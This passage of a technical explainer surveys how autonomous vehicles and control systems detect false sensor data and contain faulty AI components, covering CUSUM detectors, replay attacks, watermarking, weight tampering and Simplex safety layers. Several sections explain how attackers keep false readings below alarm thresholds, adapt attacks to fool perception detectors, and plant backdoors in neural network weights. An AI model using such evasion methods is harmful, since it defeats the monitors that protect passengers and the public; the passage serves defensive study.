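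A higher share of common-cause failures lengthened the average time until a system stopped working. This doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, which covered a single trip with three working units. Without repairs, a simple majority-of-three system with independent failures lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single unit, because it stops at the second failure. When some failures strike all units together, there are fewer separate failures, so the system lasts longer on average. Average lifetime is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a car that a mechanic checks regularly.

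The model omits repairs and assumes the same failure rate for every complex part. Drago and colleagues did not validate it against real vehicles, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers, and even the ranking might change with regular maintenance. The model also sets common-cause failures and disagreements independently. In a real car they are probably linked, since making the channels more different should reduce the mistakes they share but make them disagree more often when nothing is faulty.

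## How can a system detect false inputs and resist tampering?

A system can detect a false input by comparing it with a prediction, with another sensor or with the expected effect of its own commands. None of these checks can catch a false value that agrees with all the other information the system has. Cryptography and protected hardware make it harder to alter messages and software, but they can't show that a reading is true.

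### Comparing readings with a prediction

Many detectors use a model of how the machine moves. If a car is 30 m from a stationary van and approaching at 20 m/s, the distance should be 28 m a tenth of a second later. The difference between the measured and predicted distances is the residual. If the sensor reports 28.1 m, the residual is 0.1 m, which is probably noise. If it reports 38 m, the residual is 10 m, far above any sensible threshold, and the detector raises an alarm.

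Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, distinguish between stateless tests, which judge each residual on its own, and stateful tests, which also keep track of past residuals. A common stateful test, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score:

new score = max(0, old score + |residual| − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the allowance δ above the average residual in normal operation, so that the score usually stays near zero. If δ is 0.05 m and the threshold is 0.5 m, a steady residual of 0.15 m adds 0.1 m to the score with each reading and triggers an alarm on the sixth. A stateless test with a threshold of 0.5 m would never detect this residual.

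Urbina and colleagues tried both tests in a room-sized water treatment plant, where a controller regulates the water's acidity by switching an acid pump on and off. Both tests detected a false sensor reading that kept the pump running. When the researchers kept the pump running while its status showed as off, only the stateful test detected the attack.

An alarm alone is not enough to identify its cause. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) lists four possible causes: a fault elsewhere in the vehicle, surroundings the sensor can't cope with, a cyber-attack, and a fault in the sensor itself. If the brakes fail, for example, the distance to the van shrinks faster than the model predicts. The residual is large, but the sensor is right, so ignoring it would make matters worse.

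### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a detector in a car makes ten checks a second, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. That is 36,000 checks an hour, with an average of 3.6 false alarms. If the car braked hard each time, the detector would probably cause more accidents than it prevented. Monitoring 20 signals this way would produce an average of 72 false alarms an hour.

Because attacks are rare, almost all alarms would be false. If someone attacks a car once in 10,000 hours of driving, a detector with 3.6 false alarms an hour raises 36,000 false alarms for every attack. Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to state the expected time between false alarms rather than a percentage. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to calculate a detector's threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate.

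Raising the threshold greatly reduces false alarms if the errors follow a normal distribution. A threshold of 3.9 standard deviations then gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and raising the threshold to 5.6 cuts false alarms to about one in 1,000 hours. Real sensors tend to produce more extreme errors than this distribution predicts, so engineers need to measure the false-alarm rate on real data.

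Another option is to raise the alarm only after three suspicious readings in a row. If errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to one in 28 million hours. But fog or glare can spoil many consecutive readings, so the real improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for two more readings also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

### Staying below the threshold

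An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can choose false values that never trigger an alarm. Suppose the detector predicts each distance from the last reported one and accepts residuals of up to 0.5 m. The attacker can increase the error by almost 0.5 m with every reading, making the reported distance 10 m too long in about two seconds. An error of that size caused the 39 km/h collision in the braking example.

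The CUSUM test described above slows this attack. The attacker can use up the 0.5 m threshold once, but after that can add only 0.05 m per reading, so building up a 10 m error takes about 19 seconds. That might be enough time for another sensor to detect the error or a driver to notice it.

Detection rate is not a useful measure for an attacker who stays undetected, because it is zero by definition. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how far such an attacker can push the system in a given time, for a given interval between false alarms. In the water plant, the attacker tried to lower the pH below 5, where the acid damages the filters. This took less than three minutes against the simpler models and more than five against the most detailed one, but no model prevented it indefinitely. In a separate test on a water tank, a stateful detector with one false alarm about every 170 minutes kept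 undetected attacks from causing an overflow. A stateless detector could do this only if its threshold was set so low that it raised many false alarms.

Some attacks are undetectable however good the detector is. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) analyses linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up. An attack on such a system is undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings without an attack, from a different starting state. The constant 20 m error in satellite position described earlier is such an attack if the car has no other source of position, because the readings are exactly those of a car 20 m further along the road.

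### Replayed readings and secret test signals

In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later feeds them to the controller, where they look realistic because they were once correct. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the Stuxnet worm used this method in 2010 against Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Before each attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values. It then replayed them in a loop while it made the centrifuges spin fast enough to tear themselves apart, so the alarm software and the control room received normal readings.

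*Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) mentions adding timestamps to the data as one countermeasure. Timestamps expose an old message if the attacker can't change them, but they don't help if the attacker controls the sensor and can attach the current time to an old reading.

A more ambitious countermeasure is a watermark, a small random signal that the controller adds to its commands and keeps secret. Genuine readings contain the effect of the current signal, which replayed readings lack. Suppose a car varies its acceleration at random by plus or minus 0.1 m/s², and its accelerometer has a typical error of 0.2 m/s². The noise hides the effect in any single reading but averages out over many. After 100 readings, or ten seconds, the typical error of the average is 0.02 m/s², so an expected effect of 0.1 m/s² stands out. Halving the watermark would make the ride smoother but quadruple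 the time needed, to 40 seconds. This method could reveal a long replay, but not quickly enough to prevent a sudden collision.

*Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) evaluates watermarks by their detection rate and by how much they degrade control performance. A controller can reduce this degradation by adding the watermark only periodically, but a replay that starts between two test periods then goes undetected for longer.

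Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that, in a system with watermarks, even if every sensor is malicious, the sensors can remain undetected only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero over time. The proof assumes a linear system with known behaviour, honest actuators and a secure network. The result doesn't rule out the constant 20 m offset, because it adds no new distortion after the start and the readings still respond correctly to every command.

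Pasqualetti and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they assumed a stronger attacker, who knows the system perfectly and can alter its motion as well as its readings. Such an attacker can add a false command, calculate its effect on the readings and subtract that effect before the readings reach the controller. The watermark's effect passes through unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to know the watermark. Watermarking is therefore a good defence against someone who has compromised only the sensors, but not against someone who also controls the actuators.

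### Comparing sensors and finding the false one

Sensors that work on different physical principles are harder to deceive together, because the attacker has to make the false readings agree. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) applies this idea to industrial robots, using an overhead camera as an independent check on the robot's own measurements. If an attacker replays old joint positions, the camera can show that the arm is somewhere else. The check fails if the attacker can also replay the video.

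A machine that has to keep moving when its sensors give conflicting readings also has to identify which one to ignore. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) proposes a method for this. The software uses a map of which sensors contribute to each part of the state estimate to calculate the probability that each sensor is under attack. Suppose a machine's position estimate depends on a wheel sensor and a camera, and its angle estimate depends on the camera and an inertial sensor. Alarms about both estimates would suggest an attack on the camera, though simultaneous attacks on the other two sensors could trigger the same alarms.

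When the probability for a sensor is neither high nor low, the controller tests the sensor with a command. It calculates one state estimate with the sensor and one without it. From the commands that are safe under both estimates, it picks the one for which the two estimates predict the most different readings. Andersson and Dán tested the method on a pole balanced on a moving cart. It controlled the pole better than methods that only give suspicious readings less weight or rely on predictions, especially in long attacks. The method assumes that the attacker can't alter the commands or the detection software.

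### Detectors for AI perception

No simple equation predicts the next camera image, so detectors for AI perception usually look for inconsistencies between images or between the outputs of different neural networks. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind after measuring how three attacks on cameras affect driving. One attack blurs the image by using sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser, another adds coloured strips through electromagnetic interference, and the third digitally inserts patterns that a neural network mistakes for extra objects.

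The researchers simulated the attacks in CARLA on two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, which use neural networks to turn camera and LiDAR data into a planned path. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. Blurring had these effects:

| Blurred frames | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
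| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

So blurring about two frames a second was enough to cause collisions, even though the LiDAR was working normally. The other attacks had less regular effects. Severe interference in every frame stopped Transfuser almost immediately, but the same interference in every fourth frame left its score at 100. All the results come from one 1,130 m route, apparently with one run per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

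The AD² detector examines the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A neural network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One part of the network then compares the three views, because an attack may make them inconsistent, and another compares the current images with the previous ones. The detector labels the current images as normal or as showing one of the three attacks. It made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet, an earlier detector that was 98.1% accurate.

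A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 1,780 of the samples were normal, and if they were independent, finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. The test also used the same three attacks and the same simulator as the detector's training. Sahu and colleagues tried methods that look for unusual images without having learned the attacks. These distinguished blurred images from normal ones fairly well but mostly failed on the other two kinds, so new attacks might be much harder to detect. The study didn't connect the detector to the driving systems, so it doesn't show whether an alarm would have prevented any collisions.

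Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and adapts to it. They argue that adapting would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This argument is plausible for two of the attacks, but not for the digital one, where the attacker can already change individual pixels.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, did test adaptation. Their detector compares a network that draws boxes around objects with one that traces the objects' outlines. The agreement score is twice the number of matching objects divided by the total number of detections. If one network finds ten objects, the other finds eight and six match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A low score suggests an attack. For one pair of networks, the results were:

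| Images | Accuracy of boxes | Accuracy of outlines | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the box network | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on both networks | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both, adapted to the detector | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adapted attack made the two networks produce similar wrong answers and still ruined the accuracy of both. With the best pairs of networks, the detector ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one 99.9% of the time when the attacker ignored the detector, and 95% of the time against the adapted attack. Chen and colleagues consider this still effective. However, the 95% measures how often the detector ranks the two images correctly, and the share of attacks it catches might be much lower at the very low false-alarm rate that a car needs.

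Other detectors have done worse. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) adapted an attack on drones' tracking software, which cut one detector's detection rate from 60.7% to 2.8% and another's from 88.8% to 52.4%. Testing a detector only against attackers who don't know about it is therefore a poor way to judge its security.

### Who sent a reading, and whether it is true

Message authentication lets a receiver check that a message came from a holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. The sender uses the key to calculate a short tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and checks that the tags match. If the message includes a counter, the receiver can also reject old messages that someone sends again. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, and each guess at a 24-bit tag has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being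 correct.

Message authentication would have stopped the attacks in the water plant as Urbina and colleagues carried them out. They inserted a device between the sensors and the controller and altered the messages passing through it. The controller accepted the altered messages because the network's protocol had no authentication.

Authentication shows who sent a reading, but not whether the reading is true. A LiDAR sensor that receives false laser echoes calculates a wrong distance and attaches a valid authentication tag to it. An attacker can also mislead a satellite receiver by picking up digitally signed signals in one place and rebroadcasting them in another. The signatures remain valid, but the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna instead of its own.

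An authorised person can also misuse a key. Satchidanandan and Kumar cite a disgruntled former employee in Maroochy Shire, Australia, who had the credentials to control a sewage system and used them to cause a series of faults. Authentication therefore complements the physical checks described earlier but can't replace them.

### Protecting software, memory and records

Software signing lets a machine detect whether a program has been altered. The manufacturer calculates a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it with a private key. The machine checks the signature with the matching public key before it installs the program. Secure start-up repeats this check whenever the machine is switched on. A small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it until the whole system is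 running.

A valid signature doesn't mean the software is safe. The software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX was exactly what Boeing had installed. An attacker may also try to reinstall an old version with a valid signature and a known weakness. Machines can reject older versions, but the manufacturer needs a way to authorise exceptions, because an older version is sometimes safer. Most of the affected A320s had to go back to earlier software after the JetBlue incident.

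Remote attestation lets an outside computer check what a machine is running. The outside computer sends a random number, and a protected chip in the machine returns that number with hashes of the loaded software, all signed with the chip's key. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer. But the hashes usually describe the software as it was when it loaded, so they may not reveal later changes in memory.

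Error-correcting memory can repair or detect some of those changes, including the bit flips that an attacker can cause by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. It is less reliable when three or more bits flip in the same block of data. It does not protect against an attacker who can write to memory normally, because the hardware calculates correct check bits for the false value.

Isolation limits which parts of a system can write to memory or send commands. In a car, for example, a gateway can block messages from the entertainment system to the brakes, so that a malicious app can't order the car to stop. But the gateway must let the car's planning software send braking commands, so if that software is compromised, it can still send harmful ones.

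Tamper-evident logs help investigators find out what happened. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain or delete the latest entries, so a copy of the most recent hash should be stored elsewhere. The log also can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

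### Tampering with model weights

An attacker who can change a neural network's weights can alter how it steers or brakes without falsifying sensor data. The program around the network can remain as the manufacturer signed it. The attacker might replace the stored weights file, alter the weights in memory, or corrupt the model before the developer releases it.

Signing the weights file and checking the signature at start-up protects against later replacement of the file. To catch changes in memory, the system has to repeat the check while it runs. A computer that can hash 1 GB per second takes 0.1 seconds to check a 100 MB network, but 100 seconds for a 100 GB model. The system can spread out the work by checking one part at a time, but an altered weight may then stay in use for longer. If a full check takes ten seconds, a car at 20 m/s could travel 200 m before the system discovers the change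 and reloads a clean copy.

Other defences limit the damage from a single change, such as a flipped exponent bit that makes a weight enormous. If the network stores each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced values, a flipped bit can change that weight by at most about half the range. The software can also cap the network's internal values at the largest ones seen in normal operation. These measures work best against random faults and crude attacks, because an attacker who can choose several bits may still find a harmful combination of small changes.

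Corruption before release is the hardest case, because the developer then signs the corrupted weights. The change may be a backdoor, which lets the network behave normally until its input contains a particular pattern that ordinary tests are unlikely to include. Developers can restrict who may change a model, keep records of where its data and weights came from, and search for inputs that cause sudden changes in behaviour. These precautions make a backdoor harder to insert and easier to find, but no current test can guarantee that a large network doesn't have one.

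## Can a simple safety layer contain a faulty AI component?

A simple safety layer can contain many faults in an AI component if it has correct sensor data, acts in time, and has a safe action available. Researchers have proved this for narrow cases, such as a car whose AI misses a stationary obstacle. The proofs don't cover a false reading that reaches both the AI and the safety layer. The supposedly safe action can also cause harm. In San Francisco, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over, and others blocked streets when they stopped during a power cut.

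A safety layer is a simple, checkable component that can override a complex one. Engineers only need to verify the simple part, which is much easier than verifying a large neural network. They also don't need several good versions of the AI, which voting would require.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

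In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct, whatever defects the fast program has.

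Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no quick way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether a simple controller could still recover after the command, which is easier. If it could, the machine carries out the command, even if it is a poor one. If not, a monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. This is a form of runtime assurance, which monitors a system as it operates and switches to a safe action before the system breaks a safety condition.

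The monitor has to switch before the last point at which recovery is possible. The braking car from earlier needs 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond, the car can travel 4 m before it starts braking, so the monitor has to switch when the obstacle is 32.6 m away. If it waited until 28.6 m, the car could hit the obstacle at 7.5 m/s. Switching at 60 m would also be safe, but the monitor would then interrupt the AI while the car still had plenty of room to steer around the obstacle.

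Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

According to Sha, the simple part must run on time, work correctly despite every fault the designers have considered, and be immune to corruption by faults in the complex part. Simplicity alone is not enough. MCAS on the 737 MAX was a fairly simple program, but one faulty sensor was enough to make it dangerous.

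### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two physical examples for *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In the first, a motor has to keep a pole upright by swinging a horizontal arm. A small neural network normally controls the motor, and a standard linear controller is the backup.

The researchers estimated the set of states from which the backup can recover. A state x consists of two angles and two speeds, which the monitor combines into one number, xᵀPx, where P is a fixed matrix of weights. This number is 0 at perfect balance, and the backup can recover from any state where it is below 1. With a single angle and an invented limit of 10°, the formula would be (angle/10°)², so an angle of 5° would give 0.25. The monitor switches to the backup at 1 and returns control to the network only below 0.1, or about 3° in this example. The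 gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching.

When someone pushed the pole hard, the network started to lose control, and the backup restored the balance. The monitor can also switch to the backup if the network's output is late. Late output is a real possibility, since the slowest took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The pendulum's safety guarantee is incomplete because a bad command could move the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one in a single step. To prevent this, the monitor should check the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this check because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments, but a designer of a car or an aircraft could hardly rely on that result.

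The second example is a small rover that drives down a corridor. Its monitor uses three distance zones. The safety layer limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and stops the rover in the inner one. A person must then approve a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safety layer sent a stop command within 0.1 seconds. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover weaved more than usual, but the safety layer limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course.

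A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual ones, isolated the safety layer from the network. The network's side had the camera and the internet connection, and the safe side had the LiDAR and the motors. The simulated attacker only multiplied the network's output and did not try to break through the hypervisor, so the test is better evidence for the speed limits than for the isolation. The rover's safe side also ran Linux and a large robotics package that Nesti and colleagues found complex and sometimes unpredictable, so the safety layer was no longer simple enough to verify easily.

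### A detector with a guaranteed range

The pendulum's monitor gets its angles directly from sensors, but a car's monitor needs the positions of obstacles, and the AI may have missed one. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second obstacle detector that uses LiDAR and simple geometry instead of machine learning.

A LiDAR has a stack of lasers that point at slightly different angles. In each direction, the detector starts with the nearest point on the ground and calculates the slope from each point to the next. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the detector marks an obstacle. When two neighbouring lasers hit a vertical surface, the slope goes from 0° to 90° in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more and the detector must mark an obstacle.

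The laser beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle further away has to be taller for the detector to be certain of finding it. The guarantee covers any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the LiDAR and the detector's settings. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) contains the original proof.

This range determines a maximum safe speed. If the car can brake at a, the delay before braking is L and the distance available for stopping is D, the limit is

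v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With no delay, this is simply the speed from which the car can stop within D. The following examples use invented values of k = 0.03 and b = 0.12 m, with braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a safety margin of 0.1 m:

| Lowest obstacle the car must detect | Guaranteed detection distance | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 6 m | 9.3 m/s (34 km/h) |
| 0.75 m | 21 m | 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) |
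| 1.5 m | 46 m | 26.2 m/s (94 km/h) |

Someone therefore has to decide how small an obstacle the car may fail to detect. For the 0.75 m rear of a saloon car, Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.71 m/s with their own simulated LiDAR. That figure is slightly optimistic because it assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds, while their slowest measured computing times add up to about 0.05 seconds. Waiting for the next LiDAR scan could add another 0.1 seconds, and the total delay of 0.15 seconds would reduce the limit to about 16.7 m/s.

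Weather matters much more. The researchers use a rule of thumb that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A 100 m range falls to 10 m in haze, which lowers the speed limit to about 12 m/s. In dense fog it falls to 1 m, which is too short for the LiDAR to reach the ground ahead, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with the AI's list. If the AI has missed one that the car could hit within its stopping time, the safety layer brakes. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle. Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed, an error that a detector without labels can't make. But the safety layer's guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered that pedestrian, who was walking into the car's lane.

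Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on real LiDAR data from 16 clear-weather scenes. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, counting the same object again in each frame. An automatic check accepted 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 cases by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two, and concluded that the detector had missed nothing. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own detector, and many of the cases were nearly identical.

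Another 2,400 simulations varied the car's speed and its distance to a stationary vehicle. Below 17.71 m/s, a car with a blinded AI had the same outcomes as one that braked from the start. Above that speed, the car with the blinded AI crashed more often.

The safety layer intervenes only when the AI fails to detect an obstacle. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the AI detects it, the safety layer leaves the decision to the AI, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that swerving or braking could cause a worse collision, and the safety layer can't assess that risk. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where the AI detects an obstacle but its planner still chooses a dangerous path.

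*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the method's guarantee from cars to air taxis, assuming that obstacles are too large to fit between the laser beams.

### When may the safety layer use the AI's output?

A safety layer whose detector ignores lanes may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. The AI can usually locate the lanes, but safety standards bar safety layers from using unverified AI output. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when a designer can let the safety layer use such output without losing the original guarantee.

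They draw the driving software as a graph, with a node for each function and an arrow wherever one function depends on another. Faults travel along the arrows, each with some probability. The arrows form no loops, and all paths end at a single node, such as the planner. Suppose the AI's lane detector and obstacle detector both feed the planner. A lane fault causes a planning failure with probability f₁, and an obstacle fault does so with probability f₂ unless the safety layer intervenes. If the safety layer also uses the lane detector, a lane fault corrupts the safety layer with probability f₃. The chance of a planning failure is then:

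| Faulty AI function | AI alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detector only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Obstacle detector only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The zero in the second row represents the guarantee, which still holds with the new connection. When both functions fail, the obstacle fault gets through only if the lane fault has also corrupted the safety layer, so f₂ becomes f₂f₃. With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.2, the chance of failure is 0.9 for the AI alone, 0.58 for Synergistic Simplex and 0.5 for Perception Simplex. In this case, Synergistic Simplex is somewhat riskier than the earlier Perception Simplex, but it makes fewer unnecessary stops.

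The result is different for functions upstream of the AI's obstacle detector, which the detector depends on. For example, a program that cleans up the LiDAR data might wrongly delete a parked van, causing the AI to miss it. In Perception Simplex, the safety layer uses the original data, so it finds the van and brakes. If it used the cleaned data, it would miss the van too. If the AI's error has an 80% chance of causing a planning failure and the cleaning fault has a 20% chance of corrupting the safety layer, using the cleaned data raises the chance of failure from 0 to 16%. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit upstream connections. They also exclude functions downstream of the obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their model can't analyse.

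The paper's definition of independence requires only that neither function depends on the other, so two functions that both depend on a third still qualify. In the experiments, a single driving model called TransFuser++ produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data, so a fault in an early part of the model could corrupt both. Suppose the obstacle detector is wrong in 1 frame in 100 and the lane detector in 1 in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 frame in 100,000. If half of the lane errors have a cause that also corrupts the obstacles, both are wrong in about 1 in 2,000. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover frames where both are wrong, and the shared cause makes those about 50 times as common.

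The safety layer can also send information to the AI. When the AI proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it data about the obstacle it missed and requests a new plan. The safety layer then checks the new plan and brakes if that is unsafe too. The system therefore carries out only actions that have passed the check or a safe action prepared in advance. This guarantee assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available.

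### What happened in the trials

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane connection in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each combination. The car approached a stationary obstacle that the AI did not detect, either in the car's lane or just inside the next one. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the car's lane but only released the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed runs |
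|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The researchers ensured that the AI alone would always crash by recording its commands on an empty road and replaying them with the obstacle present. The ten collisions therefore show what happens when the AI doesn't detect an obstacle, but not how often TransFuser++ would miss one. The improvement from 10% to 70% is probably real, but with only ten runs, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

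With the obstacle in their own lane, neither guarded car completed the route, because each run ended once the car had stopped. TransFuser++ cannot accept an extra obstacle and replan, so the researchers tested that connection in another simulator, nuPlan, with a different planner. There, 29 of 39 runs (74%) completed the route. Runs succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the safety layer had to brake. No system in the trials used both connections, so their combined effect is unknown.

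### A sensor that deceives both layers

The most serious limit is that the proof assumes working sensors. The AI and the safety layer use the same LiDAR, so a false reading can defeat both. Suppose a car travels at the 17.71 m/s limit and its LiDAR reads 10 m too far. The safety layer brakes when the measured distance is about 21 m, but the true distance is about 11 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. An attacker who uses a laser to remove the obstacle from the LiDAR data could prevent any braking. *Perception Simplex* explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope.

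Bansal and colleagues reply that sensor failures are a separate problem that existing methods should handle. This is a reasonable division of work, but it limits what the proof can establish about a whole car, since existing methods can't catch every false reading. A separate sensor for the safety layer would help if it doesn't fail for the same reason and has its own guarantee.

The proof also assumes stationary obstacles. The researchers say it remains valid for obstacles moving away, since these leave the car more room, and therefore applies to motorways with separated carriageways. This is true of a car ahead, even one that brakes hard, because it comes to rest further along the road, but not of a car that cuts in at close range and then brakes. The speed limit also hinders motorway use. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² needs 60 m to stop, nearly three times the guaranteed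 range in their simulation.

Finally, the trials assumed correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues compare this to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that can't find its lane is unsafe anyway. Their formula suggests that the lane connection creates a new kind of failure, although they say it doesn't. If the lane detector wrongly places a van in the next lane, Perception Simplex still brakes for it, but Synergistic Simplex may only release the accelerator.

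### Commands that are safe but wrong

A safety layer prevents only the failures that its designers defined. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty commands that made them skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up the fuel budget. All of these can happen without a collision, and a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the faults. The cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor.

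Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicts the results of each command several steps ahead. If the command would make the car unsafe or unable to complete its mission, the monitor rejects it and switches to a fallback action, in which the car slows down and follows its lane. This raised the success rate to 73% in 108 runs. In a smaller test with a neural network choosing the commands, the success rate rose similarly, from 28% to 75%.

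The monitor needed to look several steps ahead. It reached only 52% to 54% when it predicted one or two steps, but four steps were enough for it to reach 72%. However, the four-step version also rejected 8% of good commands on drives without faults.

In all 30 remaining failures, the system had switched to the fallback action. Of these runs, 24 involved a driving-safety failure and 21 took place in dense traffic. Better detection alone would therefore not have been enough, because the car also needed a better response.

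### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet (6 m) with her underneath, causing severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes the second movement as a fallback action, in which the car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. Moving to the kerb would have been sensible after a minor side collision, but the engineering firm Exponent concluded that the software had mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact (reported in Carrier Management, 2024). The car could have stayed where it was. Instead, it drove on at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

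Two more errors contributed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car had miscalculated its position and did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The woman's legs were in a side camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track her. Exponent found no problem with the sensors.

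A car needs to know accurately where it is and what is around it to pull over, but not to stay still after a stop. Cruise's fallback action, pulling over, therefore relied on the same perception and positioning software that had just made mistakes, a dependence that Simplex is meant to avoid. Extra sensors near the ground might have helped, but a safety layer like Perception Simplex probably would not have, since its guarantee doesn't cover obstacles so close that the roof LiDAR has no point on the ground in front of them.

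People could not intervene in time either. Fortune (2024) reported that the car had already begun to pull over when Cruise's remote staff received a three-second video of the crash. At 7.7 mph, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds.

### The Waymo robotaxis that waited

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described driverless Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing.

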